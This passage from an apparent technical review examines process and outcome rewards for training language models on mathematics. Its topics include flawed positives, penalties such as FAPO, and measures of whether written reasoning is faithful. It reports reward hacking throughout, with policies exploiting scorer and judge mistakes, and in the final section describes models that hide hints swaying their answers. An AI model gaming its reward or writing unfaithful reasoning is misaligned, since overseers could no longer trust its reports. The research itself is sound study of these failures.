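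The 40 features were selected because they differ most between the two kinds of text, and formatting is an obvious difference. A PRM could detect the formatting and still base its score on the mathematics, so this is not direct evidence that the PRM relies on style, though Dontsov and colleagues describe it that way. Switching off the 40 features and measuring how the scores change would be a better test. The team acknowledges that it studied only one PRM and could not compare the solutions with the PRM's full training data.

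*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that leaving out the question had little effect on reward models' rankings, while cutting steps from the solution changed the scores considerably. This makes it more plausible that scorers depend on the usual structure of a solution and become unreliable when that structure changes.

### Solutions that change course

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) defines a long chain of thought by what the model does as well as by its length: it explores several paths, returns to an earlier point when one fails, and finds and corrects its own mistakes. Applied to the price of 12 pens, such a solution might run:

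1. 12 / 3 = 3.
2. Wait, 3 × 3 is only 9, so 12 / 3 = 4.
3. Could the price be 2 dollars per pen? Then the total would be 24.
4. No, 2 dollars buys 3 pens, so the total is 4 × 2 = 8.

The final argument is sound, but a PRM trained on short, direct solutions has little basis for scoring it. The Qwen team cut its training solutions at the first step labelled wrong, so a PRM trained on them has no examples of a correction like line 2. Line 3 is false as a statement about the question but reasonable as an idea to test. If the worst step sets the score, the slip in line 1 still determines the score even though line 2 corrects it. Splitting the text at blank lines can also produce a step that is only the word "Wait", which contains nothing to judge.

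*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared four kinds of scorer over 14 subjects and argues, from theory and experiment, that a PRM's risk of error also grows with the length of the reasoning. Generative outcome scorers, which write out an assessment of the whole solution, gave the most consistent gains. The paper found that keeping only labels that pass a consensus check changed the distribution of solution lengths in the training data, so a filter meant to improve labels can itself create a distribution shift.

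*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) describes a PRM built for these traces. Its step scores combine correctness, coherence and progress towards the final response. To score the trace as a whole, the method extracts the general strategy, has a model write several new solutions that follow it, and uses them to judge whether the strategy works. A trace with a good plan can then earn credit despite false starts. But an invalid strategy can also pass this test. On the original pen question, "subtract the number of packs from the number of pens" would pass every time.

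### Keeping the policy near the scorer's data

A common remedy is to penalize the policy in proportion to its KL divergence from the original model, as GRPO does. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the penalty made the policy stop at a smaller divergence but did not change the gold reward at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The penalty also doesn't distinguish good changes to the policy from bad ones. Suppose that once in 1,000 attempts, the original policy answers with only a promise to work step by step. A policy that always gives that answer has a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9. A policy that improves its 5,000-token solutions by changing its choices slightly throughout, with an average divergence of 0.01 per token, has a total divergence of 50. A penalty strong enough to stop the policy from collapsing into the promise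 could therefore also prevent the improvement.

### Combining scorers and retrieving examples

An ensemble scores each solution with several reward models and takes the average or the lowest score. A solution that exploits one scorer's mistake should do badly with the others, provided they don't make the same mistake. If n scorers have errors with the same variance v, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

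v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 1/2, five scorers reduce the variance to 60% of v, and no number of scorers can reduce it below 50%. Taking the lowest score doesn't help with shared errors either, because all the scorers give the same wrong verdict. In a 2023 paper, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs with different weaknesses, since the Skywork PRM rewarded elaborate nonsense and the Qwen PRM rewarded saying nothing, but they did not test such a combination.

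Retrieval searches a library of labelled solutions for similar questions or steps and adds them to the PRM's input at the time of scoring. This can help with unfamiliar questions, but only if the library contains something relevant and the labels are right. If the price of 3 pens rises to 5 dollars, the closest match may be the original question, where the price was 2 dollars. If the labels are based on final answers, that example would present 12 − 4 = 8 as a correct step.

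### Updating the scorer during training

The most direct remedy is to retrain the scorer on the policy's new solutions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new scorer for each, and α and β stay the same, the gold reward becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining in k stages therefore adds βd log k, so each doubling of the number of stages adds βd log 2. The α term doesn't change, so errors that act like ordinary noise remain. The formula is a projection from single-stage runs, not a result from repeated retraining.

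PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), updates a PRM throughout training without step labels. The PRM is itself a language model, π_φ, and a fixed reference model, π_ref, stays alongside it. The reward for token yₜ is

rₜ = β · log( π_φ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ),

where β is now a scaling constant. A token earns a positive reward if the PRM gives it a higher probability than the reference model does. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, the reward is β log 2, or about 0.69β.

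Each round begins with new rollouts from the policy. An answer checker marks each one right or wrong, and the PRM learns to predict those marks from the sum of the token rewards. The policy then trains on both the updated token rewards and the outcome reward. If the policy starts producing a kind of wrong solution that the PRM overrates, the checker marks those solutions wrong and the next PRM update lowers their scores.

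This works only where a program can check answers, so it doesn't extend PRMs to proofs or open-ended questions. The marks also constrain only the total score for each solution. The PRM divides that total among the tokens according to what it generalizes from other solutions, and no label identifies the invalid step. Rollout B is marked "right" in every round, so updating the PRM on fresh rollouts raises the score of B's invalid subtraction along with the rest of the solution.

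## Right answers from faulty reasoning

A flawed positive, such as rollout B, has the correct final answer but at least one invalid step, so even a perfect answer checker gives it full reward.

Every outcome reward gives B the same score as the sound rollout A. An outcome reward depends only on the question and the final answer, so it is some function g(question, answer). A and B both answer 8 to the same question, so both receive g(question, 8). Subtracting a baseline or dividing by the standard deviation changes both rewards in the same way.

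Other questions can distinguish the two methods. If 3 pens cost p dollars, 12 pens cost 4p dollars, but B's subtraction always gives 8. Suppose the training questions set p to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 equally often. Counting packs is then always right, while the subtraction is right only when p is 2, or one time in five. Training favors counting packs overall, though it still rewards the subtraction in those cases. Researchers have to measure whether this is enough to remove flawed positives, because the result depends on the questions and the model.

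### Counting reasoning errors separately

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K's school math problems and measured two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The trace error, or rate of flawed positives, is the share of right-answer solutions with at least one incorrect step. Human annotators measured it by checking 200 right-answer solutions from each model.

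Some models learned by imitating human solutions. Others started with only five worked examples in the prompt, wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and trained on the ones with right answers. At test time, every model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a trained scorer helped choose one.

| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
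| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then own right answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Own right answers | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The models in the first two rows had nearly the same final-answer error, but the one trained on its own right answers made more reasoning errors. In the third row, further training on right answers reduced the final-answer error by about 2 points but left the trace error roughly unchanged.

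The trace error rates are imprecise because the annotators often disagreed. For the model in the first row, both annotators found an error in 7.9% of solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. The 19.8% is the average of the two annotators' rates.

Uesato and colleagues trained the outcome scorer only on whether final answers were right, yet its predictions agreed more closely with human labels for the reasoning steps than with the answer labels. When they used this scorer as the reward for the model that started with only five worked examples, the trace error fell to 5.5%. Perhaps a scorer can learn to recognize valid arithmetic more easily than it can learn which mistakes cancel out. The team warns that the effect may be specific to this dataset.

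### Six kinds of flaw

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with outcome rewards and collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from four benchmarks. Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of the ways flawed solutions reached right answers, and four human annotators then checked the solutions and refined the list.

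| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2, 3 and declaring a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct answer after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming without proof that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
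| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

B's subtraction is a numerical coincidence, unlike a typical miracle step. In one typical example, a model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and on the next line writes the correct answer, x = 73.

These flaws vary in seriousness. A solution that fails to rule out x = 0 may need only one more line, but a miracle step leaves the answer unsupported. Graders are most likely to disagree about the most common category, because a missing check can count as an invalid step or as an omission.

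The annotators also judged 859 solutions with right answers, taken from this model and a second version trained with a rubric reward. They found flaws in 14% of those on MATH500, 41% on AIME 2024, 45% on AMC 2023 and 53% on OlympiadBench. A right answer is therefore much weaker evidence of sound reasoning on competition problems than on easier ones. Across all four benchmarks, 38% of the right-answer solutions from the model trained on outcomes had flaws.

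### Many attempts and a strict judge

Flawed positives inflate pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N solutions has the right answer. Mang and colleagues also report a verified version, which counts a solution only if Gemini-2.5-Pro rates its reasoning as sound. On AIME 2024, the outcome-trained model's verified pass@1024 was 26.7%, 31.2 percentage points below its standard score. The standard score kept rising as N grew, while the verified score seemed to level off around N = 64.

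Gemini was stricter than the human annotators. It rejected 93 of the 555 solutions they considered sound and approved 9 of the 304 they considered flawed. The annotators had accepted 24% of the solutions Gemini rejected, although the paper says that Gemini makes "very few spurious accusations". Using Gemini's verdicts instead of the annotators' would raise the share of solutions counted as flawed in this sample from 35% to 45%.

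Over-strictness matters less when N is large, because a problem with many sound solutions needs only one to pass, but wrong approvals matter more. Suppose a model produces 100 flawed positives for a problem and no sound solutions. If the judge independently approves each with a probability of 3%, there is a 95% chance that at least one passes. The judge's errors on one problem are probably correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but verified pass@1024 could still be too high. The gap between right answers and sound solutions might then be larger than 31.2 points.

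### Answers without reasoning

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning first and used beam search to collect its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of the problems where the model had written a miracle step, compared with 63% of those where its solution had another kind of flaw.

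The team thinks that the model memorized some answers during pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text. When a derivation fails, the model can then jump to the answer it remembers. The case rests mostly on ruling out alternatives:

- The problems aren't simple enough to solve at a glance, since the model solves fewer than 20% of the competition problems on a single attempt even with reasoning.
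- Blind guessing wouldn't work. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.
- The candidates cover wide ranges that vary by problem, which the team takes as a sign that the model isn't using a simple rule of thumb. The success rate was also similar on OlympiadBench, where answers include formulas and functions.

On one of the AIME problems, the model's candidates look more like guesses at plausible fractions than attempts to remember an answer. The problem asks how many whole numbers up to 2024 have a certain property, and the correct answer is 809, about two fifths of 2024. The model's candidates included 1012, 675, 1350, 506 and 1518, which are about a half, a third, two thirds, a quarter and three quarters of 2024.

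The difference between 83% and 63% also has more than one possible explanation. A miracle step can succeed only if the model gets the answer from somewhere other than its written derivation. Miracle steps are therefore likely to occur on problems whose answers the model can easily recall or estimate. Mang and colleagues concede that the link with memorization is correlational and that guessing, estimation and simple problems may contribute. Repeating the test on problems written after the model's training would help, because the model couldn't have memorized those answers.

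### Newer models

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions, with one attempt at each and human annotators to check the reasoning. These are the numbers of flawed solutions among the right answers:

| Model | Flawed solutions among right answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4 of 29 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 8 of 27 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking | 11 of 26 |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 |

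The team chose these questions to provoke the failure. The small Qwen model had answered each one correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only through flawed reasoning. The rates show that larger models can fail in the same way, but not how often they do on ordinary questions. They are also imprecise, with a 95% interval for GPT-5 of about 4% to 32%. The annotators found o4-mini hard to judge because it left out many steps, which may have raised its rate.

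*Reasoning Jury* (2026) measured this more recently, using a panel of language models to find defects in solutions. On the 2026 AIME, the model nemotron-3-super answered 80% of problems correctly. The panel found an average of 0.99 defects per right-answer solution and classed 0.17 of them as fatal. Wrong-answer solutions averaged 4.86 defects, 2.31 of them fatal. At most 17% of the right-answer solutions had a fatal defect, since some may have had more than one. The share with a defect of any kind could be much higher. These results cover one model judged by other models, but unlike the 32 questions above, the exam wasn't selected to produce flawed positives.

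### What happens to flawed positives in training

Ding and colleagues tracked flawed positives, which are right answers reached by faulty reasoning, through training. They first had three models solve questions from DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and used Qwen3-32B to judge the reasoning. Between 20% and 40% of the solutions with right answers had flawed reasoning. The share was highest on questions the model rarely solved.

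When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with outcome rewards, accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. The pattern above had suggested that this share would fall as a model improved.

In another run, the team gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first but ended with higher accuracy on the 2024 AIME. Ding and colleagues conclude that flawed positives help early in training and hurt later. At the start, a model may have few sound solutions to learn from, and a flawed positive can still contain useful steps. Once the model can produce sound solutions, giving flawed ones the same reward holds it back.

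### A penalty that takes effect later

Their method, flawed-aware policy optimization (FAPO), is meant to keep the early benefit and avoid the later harm. A right answer with sound reasoning earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and a flawed positive, which is a right answer with faulty reasoning, earns 1 − λ. By default, λ = 1, so a flawed positive earns 0. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter scorer to flag flawed positives, and FAPO penalizes the solutions it flags.

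GRPO then determines whether the penalty discourages a flawed positive, because the advantage depends on the other rollouts in the group. For the four pen rollouts, the rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C and D. The mean is −1/4, so B is above average and training still reinforces it. If D is replaced by a second sound solution, the mean rises to +1/4 and training discourages B:

| Group | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C |
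|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| A, A, B, C | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

In general, the advantage of a flawed positive becomes negative when

(sound right answers) / (wrong answers) > 2/λ − 1.

With λ = 1, this happens as soon as right answers with sound reasoning outnumber wrong answers. A larger λ makes it happen earlier. The timing differs by question, so training can reinforce flawed positives on hard questions while discouraging them on easy ones.

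FAPO also uses some groups that ordinary GRPO does not. If every answer in a group is right but some solutions are flawed, FAPO gives the sound solutions a positive advantage and the flawed ones a negative one. Part of its benefit could come from these extra groups.

### What the penalty achieved

With a 32-billion-parameter model, FAPO beat the same training without the penalty on all six benchmarks:

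| Benchmark | Without penalty | FAPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 | 42.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5 | 33.5 |
| AMC | 85.0 | 91.6 |
| MATH | 72.8 | 74.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.6 | 33.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 51.0 | 53.1 |

The solutions were no longer than before, and running the scorer added less than 20% to the training time.

The evidence that the reasoning itself improved is weaker. When Qwen3-32B graded the solutions, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024, from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025, and from 45.7% to 42.0% on GPQA-Diamond. But Qwen3-32B also produced the labels used to train FAPO's scorer, so the policy may have learned to write solutions that Qwen3-32B accepts, including some it accepts by mistake. Human checkers reviewed 20 right-answer solutions per benchmark from each model and found flaws in 15 of 60 from the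 model trained without the penalty and 9 of 60 from the model trained with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

GPQA-Diamond has so many flawed positives because its questions are multiple choice. If a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions and guesses among four options on the rest, it gets 55% right, and 27% of those right answers are guesses. Developers who train on such questions reward the correct guesses too. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) acknowledge this problem in *Gazal-R1*, which describes a medical model they trained with GRPO entirely on multiple-choice questions.

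The default penalty, λ = 1, wasn't the best one. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 32.1 without a penalty and 36.8 with the default. It averaged 34.6 when the change came later, at two sound right answers for every wrong one, and 39.6 when it came earlier, at one sound right answer for every two wrong ones. By the formula, those settings correspond to λ = 2/3 and λ = 4/3. (The paper's table gives 1/3 and −1/3, which appear to be the resulting rewards, 1 − λ.) The early benefit of flawed positives may therefore be briefer than the default implies.

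To improve the model's reasoning, Ding and colleagues also tried rewarding the proportion of steps that came before the first error. The model learned to skip the steps it was uncertain about. Accuracy improved at first and then stalled.

### The case that outcome rewards favor sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards improve reasoning without any penalty for flawed positives. Let s be the share of a policy's rollouts with sound reasoning, a the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, and b the chance that unsound reasoning does. The argument has four parts:

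1. Sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, so a > b.
2. GRPO samples a large enough group to estimate the average reward well, and the group contains both right and wrong answers.
3. The average advantage is then (1 − s)(a − b)/σ for sound rollouts and −s(a − b)/σ for unsound ones, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is positive and the second negative.
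4. GRPO makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely, so the share of sound reasoning rises.

The pen rollouts fit the third part exactly. Only A's reasoning is sound, so s = 1/4, a = 1 and b = 1/3. The average advantage is +1 for sound reasoning and −1/3 for unsound reasoning. The second average is negative because C and D reach wrong answers and get −1 each. B's reasoning is also unsound, but its answer is right, so it gets +1 and is reinforced as much as A.

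The first premise is plausible for most questions, but Wen and colleagues accept that it can fail. A model may have picked up a bad habit in pretraining that happens to give right answers, which outcome rewards would then strengthen. If every training question priced 3 pens at 2 dollars, B's method would always work, and a policy that sometimes miscounted packs would get more reward by switching to it.

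The final step can fail even when the first premise holds. An earlier section showed how a common right solution can crowd out a rare one, and the same numbers apply here if the common solution is B's subtraction, with a probability of 40%, and the rare one is a sound calculation from the unit price, with 2%. The other 58% is wrong. Sound reasoning always gives the right answer, so a = 1, while b is 0.41. The average advantages have the signs that the theorem predicts, but after one update the subtraction rises to 45.8% and the sound calculation falls to 1.8%. This simplified example disproves the general claim, but it doesn't show what usually happens in real models.

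### Checking the reasoning with CoT-Pass@K

Yue and colleagues found that untrained models overtake trained ones when both get many attempts. Wen and colleagues use their argument to reinterpret this finding, suggesting that the untrained models may have reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. In one problem about a rhombus, the untrained model assumed the shape was a square and still got the correct answer, 480.

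To test this, the team defined CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought. If D of a model's G solutions have both a right answer and sound reasoning, the score for the question is

1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. This is the chance that K solutions drawn from the G include at least one of the D. Ordinary pass@K uses the number of right answers instead of D. For the pen rollouts with K = 2, pass@K is 5/6, and CoT-Pass@K is 1/2.

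An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged every solution three times, and the team reported results requiring one approval, a majority or all three. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the version trained with the DAPO recipe. The original model caught up on ordinary pass@K as K grew, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to K = 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, which appeared after the original model's training data ended. The advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

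These results weaken the claim that training adds nothing beyond more efficient sampling, at least for AIME problems, but how much depends on how reliable the judge is. Three verdicts from the same model on the same text are likely to share mistakes, so requiring all three may remove fewer errors than the team's calculation assumes. The team also instructed the judge to look for missing steps. If training taught the model to write out its work more fully, its score would rise even if its method stayed the same. The team checked difficult cases by hand, but mostly checked right answers that the untrained model had reached by flawed reasoning. Those cases give little information about how often the judge wrongly approved the trained model's solutions.

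### Whether the two findings conflict

The theorem is compatible with a constant share of flawed positives. Suppose 20% of a policy's rollouts are sound, and that sound reasoning gives a right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time. Now suppose training doubles the probability of every right-answer rollout and reduces all the others in proportion:

| Kind of rollout | Before | After |
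|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | 18% | 36% |
| Unsound reasoning, right answer | 8% | 16% |
| Sound reasoning, wrong answer | 2% | 1.3% |
| Unsound reasoning, wrong answer | 72% | 46.7% |

Sound reasoning rises from 20% to 37% of all rollouts, as the theorem predicts. The share of right answers that come from flawed reasoning remains 31%, close to the constant ratio that Ding and colleagues observed. A reward that treats A and B alike should leave this share unchanged.

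The example also contradicts Wen and colleagues' prediction that b, the success rate of unsound reasoning, will fall during training. Here b rises from 10% to 26%, because training removes unsound rollouts that fail and keeps the ones that succeed.

Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO training on Qwen2.5-32B and found that the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose slowly but steadily on both easy and hard questions. The flawed share therefore fell throughout training, which is harder to reconcile with measurements that show it staying flat. On easy questions, a substantial fraction of right answers still had flawed reasoning after 180 steps, when the model answered nearly all of those questions correctly.

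Both teams used the DAPO-Math questions, so the training data probably doesn't explain the difference. The models differed in size and pretraining. The judges also differed, and language models make different kinds of mistakes. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, found that PRMs more often miss the first flawed step, while general language models more often wrongly flag sound steps before it. Even GPT-5.5 in its slower setting scored between 40.7 and 80.1 depending on the subject. The teams' standards may also differ. Mang and colleagues told their judge not to count mistakes that a solution later corrects, while Ding and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance on self-correction can be a kind of flawed positive.

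A flat line could also hide an improvement in reasoning. Suppose a model always gets one question right, and the share of those answers with flawed reasoning has fallen from 30% to 15%. The model has also started to solve a harder question half the time, with flawed reasoning in 60% of those right answers. Pooling all the right answers gives a flawed share of 30%, the same as before. Averaging over questions, as Wen and colleagues did, raises the flawed share to 37.5%, because the newly solved question counts as much as the first.

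To settle the conflict, researchers could save copies of both models at several points in training, sample each copy's solutions to the same set of questions, and have both judges grade every solution. Human checkers who didn't know which copy had written a solution would then grade a sample of the ones the judges approved and rejected. If the two judges disagreed about the trend on the same solutions, the conflict would come from the judges. If they agreed that the share was flat for one model and rising for the other, the conflict would come from the models or their training.

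Developers can also test for some flaws without a judge by changing the numbers in a question. B's method and a remembered answer both fail once the price of the pens changes. A model whose accuracy rises on the original questions but not on the changed ones is probably learning methods like B's. This test would miss a forgotten check for zero or an error in a step that doesn't affect the answer, so it can't replace reading the reasoning.

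## Written reasoning that does not produce the answer

A model's written steps can be valid but not faithful, meaning that they play no part in producing its answer. For example, the model might remember the price of the pens and still write out rollout A's two lines.

Validity, persuasiveness and faithfulness can therefore come apart. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, give an example in which a model has to say which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. It correctly chose the Mississippian culture. When the question added that a Stanford professor favored the Hohokam, it switched to that answer. The last two rows of this table simplify two responses to the altered question:

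| Written reasoning | Valid | Persuasive | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 3 = 4 and 4 × 2 = 8, written after the model had settled on 8 | yes | yes | no |
| "The Hohokam are associated with temple mounds, so the answer is Hohokam" | no | yes, to a non-expert | no |
| "Mississippian fits best, but the professor chose Hohokam, so I will too" | no | no | yes, about the professor |

### Two measures of what the text does

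In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning and whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning alone.

The first measure is Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Let q be the question, t the reasoning, T its length in tokens and y the model's final answer. The team cuts the reasoning after token k and forces the model to answer at once. The probability that the model then gives to y is pₖ, and with the complete reasoning it is p_T. The score is the average difference between the two:

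CIR = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T).

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two yes-or-no probabilities a and b, it is

JS(a, b) = h((a + b)/2) − (h(a) + h(b))/2, where h(a) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a).

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence runs from 0 for equal probabilities to 1 for complete opposites. Suppose the model gives 8 a probability of 0.3 during the first half of its reasoning and 0.9 during the second half. The divergence is about 0.30 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the CIR is about 0.15. If the probability were 0.9 throughout, the CIR would be 0.

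The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), uses another model as a verifier. The team deletes the final answer wherever it appears in the reasoning, which leaves t′. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, follows t′ to an answer twice, once with the question and once without it:

SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise,

where ŷ is the verifier's answer. With the 8 deleted, "12 / 3 = 4, 4 × 2 =" still leads to 8 without the question, so it scores 1. "Find the number of packs, then multiply by the price" leads to 8 only with the question, so it scores 0.

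### What happened under outcome rewards

Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train models on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles with automatic checkers. They chose tasks that the untrained model could sometimes solve, such as rotating a grid of numbers, completing small sudokus and finding shortest paths. They trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The main results are for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

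CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Each measure held steady or rose on more than half of the tasks, so outcome rewards don't usually lower them, but they don't reliably improve them either. Where the measures were low, the text often contained no actual reasoning. On the small sudokus, the model wrote only that it would deduce the missing numbers from the rules. On another number puzzle, the Llama model ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder in its instructions.

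The team suspected that the models were solving these tasks without needing the written reasoning, so they tested this by training a second set of models to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the direct-answer models were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the models that wrote out their reasoning were 18 points more accurate.

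Results differed on harder problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This fits the same explanation, because a model that can't solve a problem directly earns more reward by using what it writes. Among the puzzles, both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks where accuracy improved less.

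The smallest Qwen model ended with low scores on most tasks, while SR generally rose for the largest. Switching to Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's divisions by length and standard deviation, changed the reasoning little on five tasks, so those divisions are probably not the cause.

### Worked examples and direct rewards

For eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, the team used OpenAI's o3-mini to write example solutions. They fine-tuned the Qwen model on the reasoning in these solutions, but not on the answers, and then ran GRPO as before.

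| Worked examples | CIR after training | SR after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples, so written reasoning could help on these tasks. Direct answering had matched it earlier only because the model hadn't found a useful way to reason. Outcome rewards can't reinforce a method that almost never appears in the rollouts.

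The team also added CIR or SR to the outcome reward, with equal weight. Rewarding either measure raised it and generally raised the other too. Accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. A policy could have raised its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the team rescored the text after deleting any paraphrase of the question. The gains remained.

Worked examples raised accuracy, but the extra rewards didn't. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the rewards carrying no new information about how to solve a task. The rewards may also have made answers depend on the text without making the text more useful. In one sample, a model trained with CIR had to find how many swaps would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It wrote out two lists of about 20 numbers, almost all in the hundreds, and answered 557. A string with one character per number in the list could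 never need that many swaps. A model trained with SR worked out that both possible patterns needed 10 swaps, then concluded that the minimum was −1. These single samples don't show how common such reasoning is, but neither measure is designed to penalize it.

### What the two measures miss

CIR depends on when the answer is settled. In the example above, where the probability of 8 jumps halfway through, adding an equal length of filler at the start raises the CIR from 0.15 to 0.22. Adding an equally long check at the end instead lowers it to 0.07. A policy rewarded for CIR can therefore increase its reward by delaying the decisive step and not checking its work. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the correlation between CIR and the length of the reasoning was 0.7. This could mean that longer reasoning has more effect on the answer, or that length itself inflates the score.

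A low CIR also doesn't prove that the model ignores its written reasoning. Yu and colleagues interpret a score of 0 to mean that the answer depends only on the question, but cutting the text tests only what the model does without it. The same model might change its answer if someone replaced its reasoning with a wrong derivation. It might also have two ways of reaching the answer, one that uses the text and one that doesn't, and switch to the second when the text is removed.

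SR doesn't test whether the model used its reasoning, so two correct lines written after the model has chosen its answer score 1. The verifier can also fill in missing steps, which is why the team calls the measure permissive. The formula compares the verifier's two answers with each other, not with the model's answer. Taken literally, it would give 1 when the verifier finds no answer both times, but the team probably didn't count those cases, since vague reasoning scored near zero.

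Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. The paper gives, as one example of clearer reasoning after training, a MATH problem about the area between y = |x| and y = −|x| + 3. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The trained model instead described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which also has an area of 4.5. A verifier that follows the triangle calculation will get 4.5 whether or not it sees the question. The solution is a flawed positive, and more solutions like it could raise either measure.

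### Whether models mention what swayed them

Reasoning can affect the answer and still leave out something else that affected it. Chua and Evans tested for this by adding cues to multiple-choice questions, such as the professor's opinion. They kept the cases where a model switched to the answer the cue suggested, and a judge model checked whether the reasoning described the cue's influence. Merely repeating the cue didn't count. These are the percentages of switched answers for which it did:

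| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside one option | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

When a user asked "Are you sure?", almost no model mentioned that the question had changed its answer. The reasoning models mentioned most cues more often than the other models did, but they still omitted them in many cases.

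Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models with six kinds of hint. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Training with outcome rewards improved these rates only modestly before the improvement levelled off. A model that learned in training to exploit hints for more reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Young interprets this as evidence that outcome training separates what a model does from what it writes. A low rate after training doesn't establish that by itself, because the model may not have mentioned such hints before training either.

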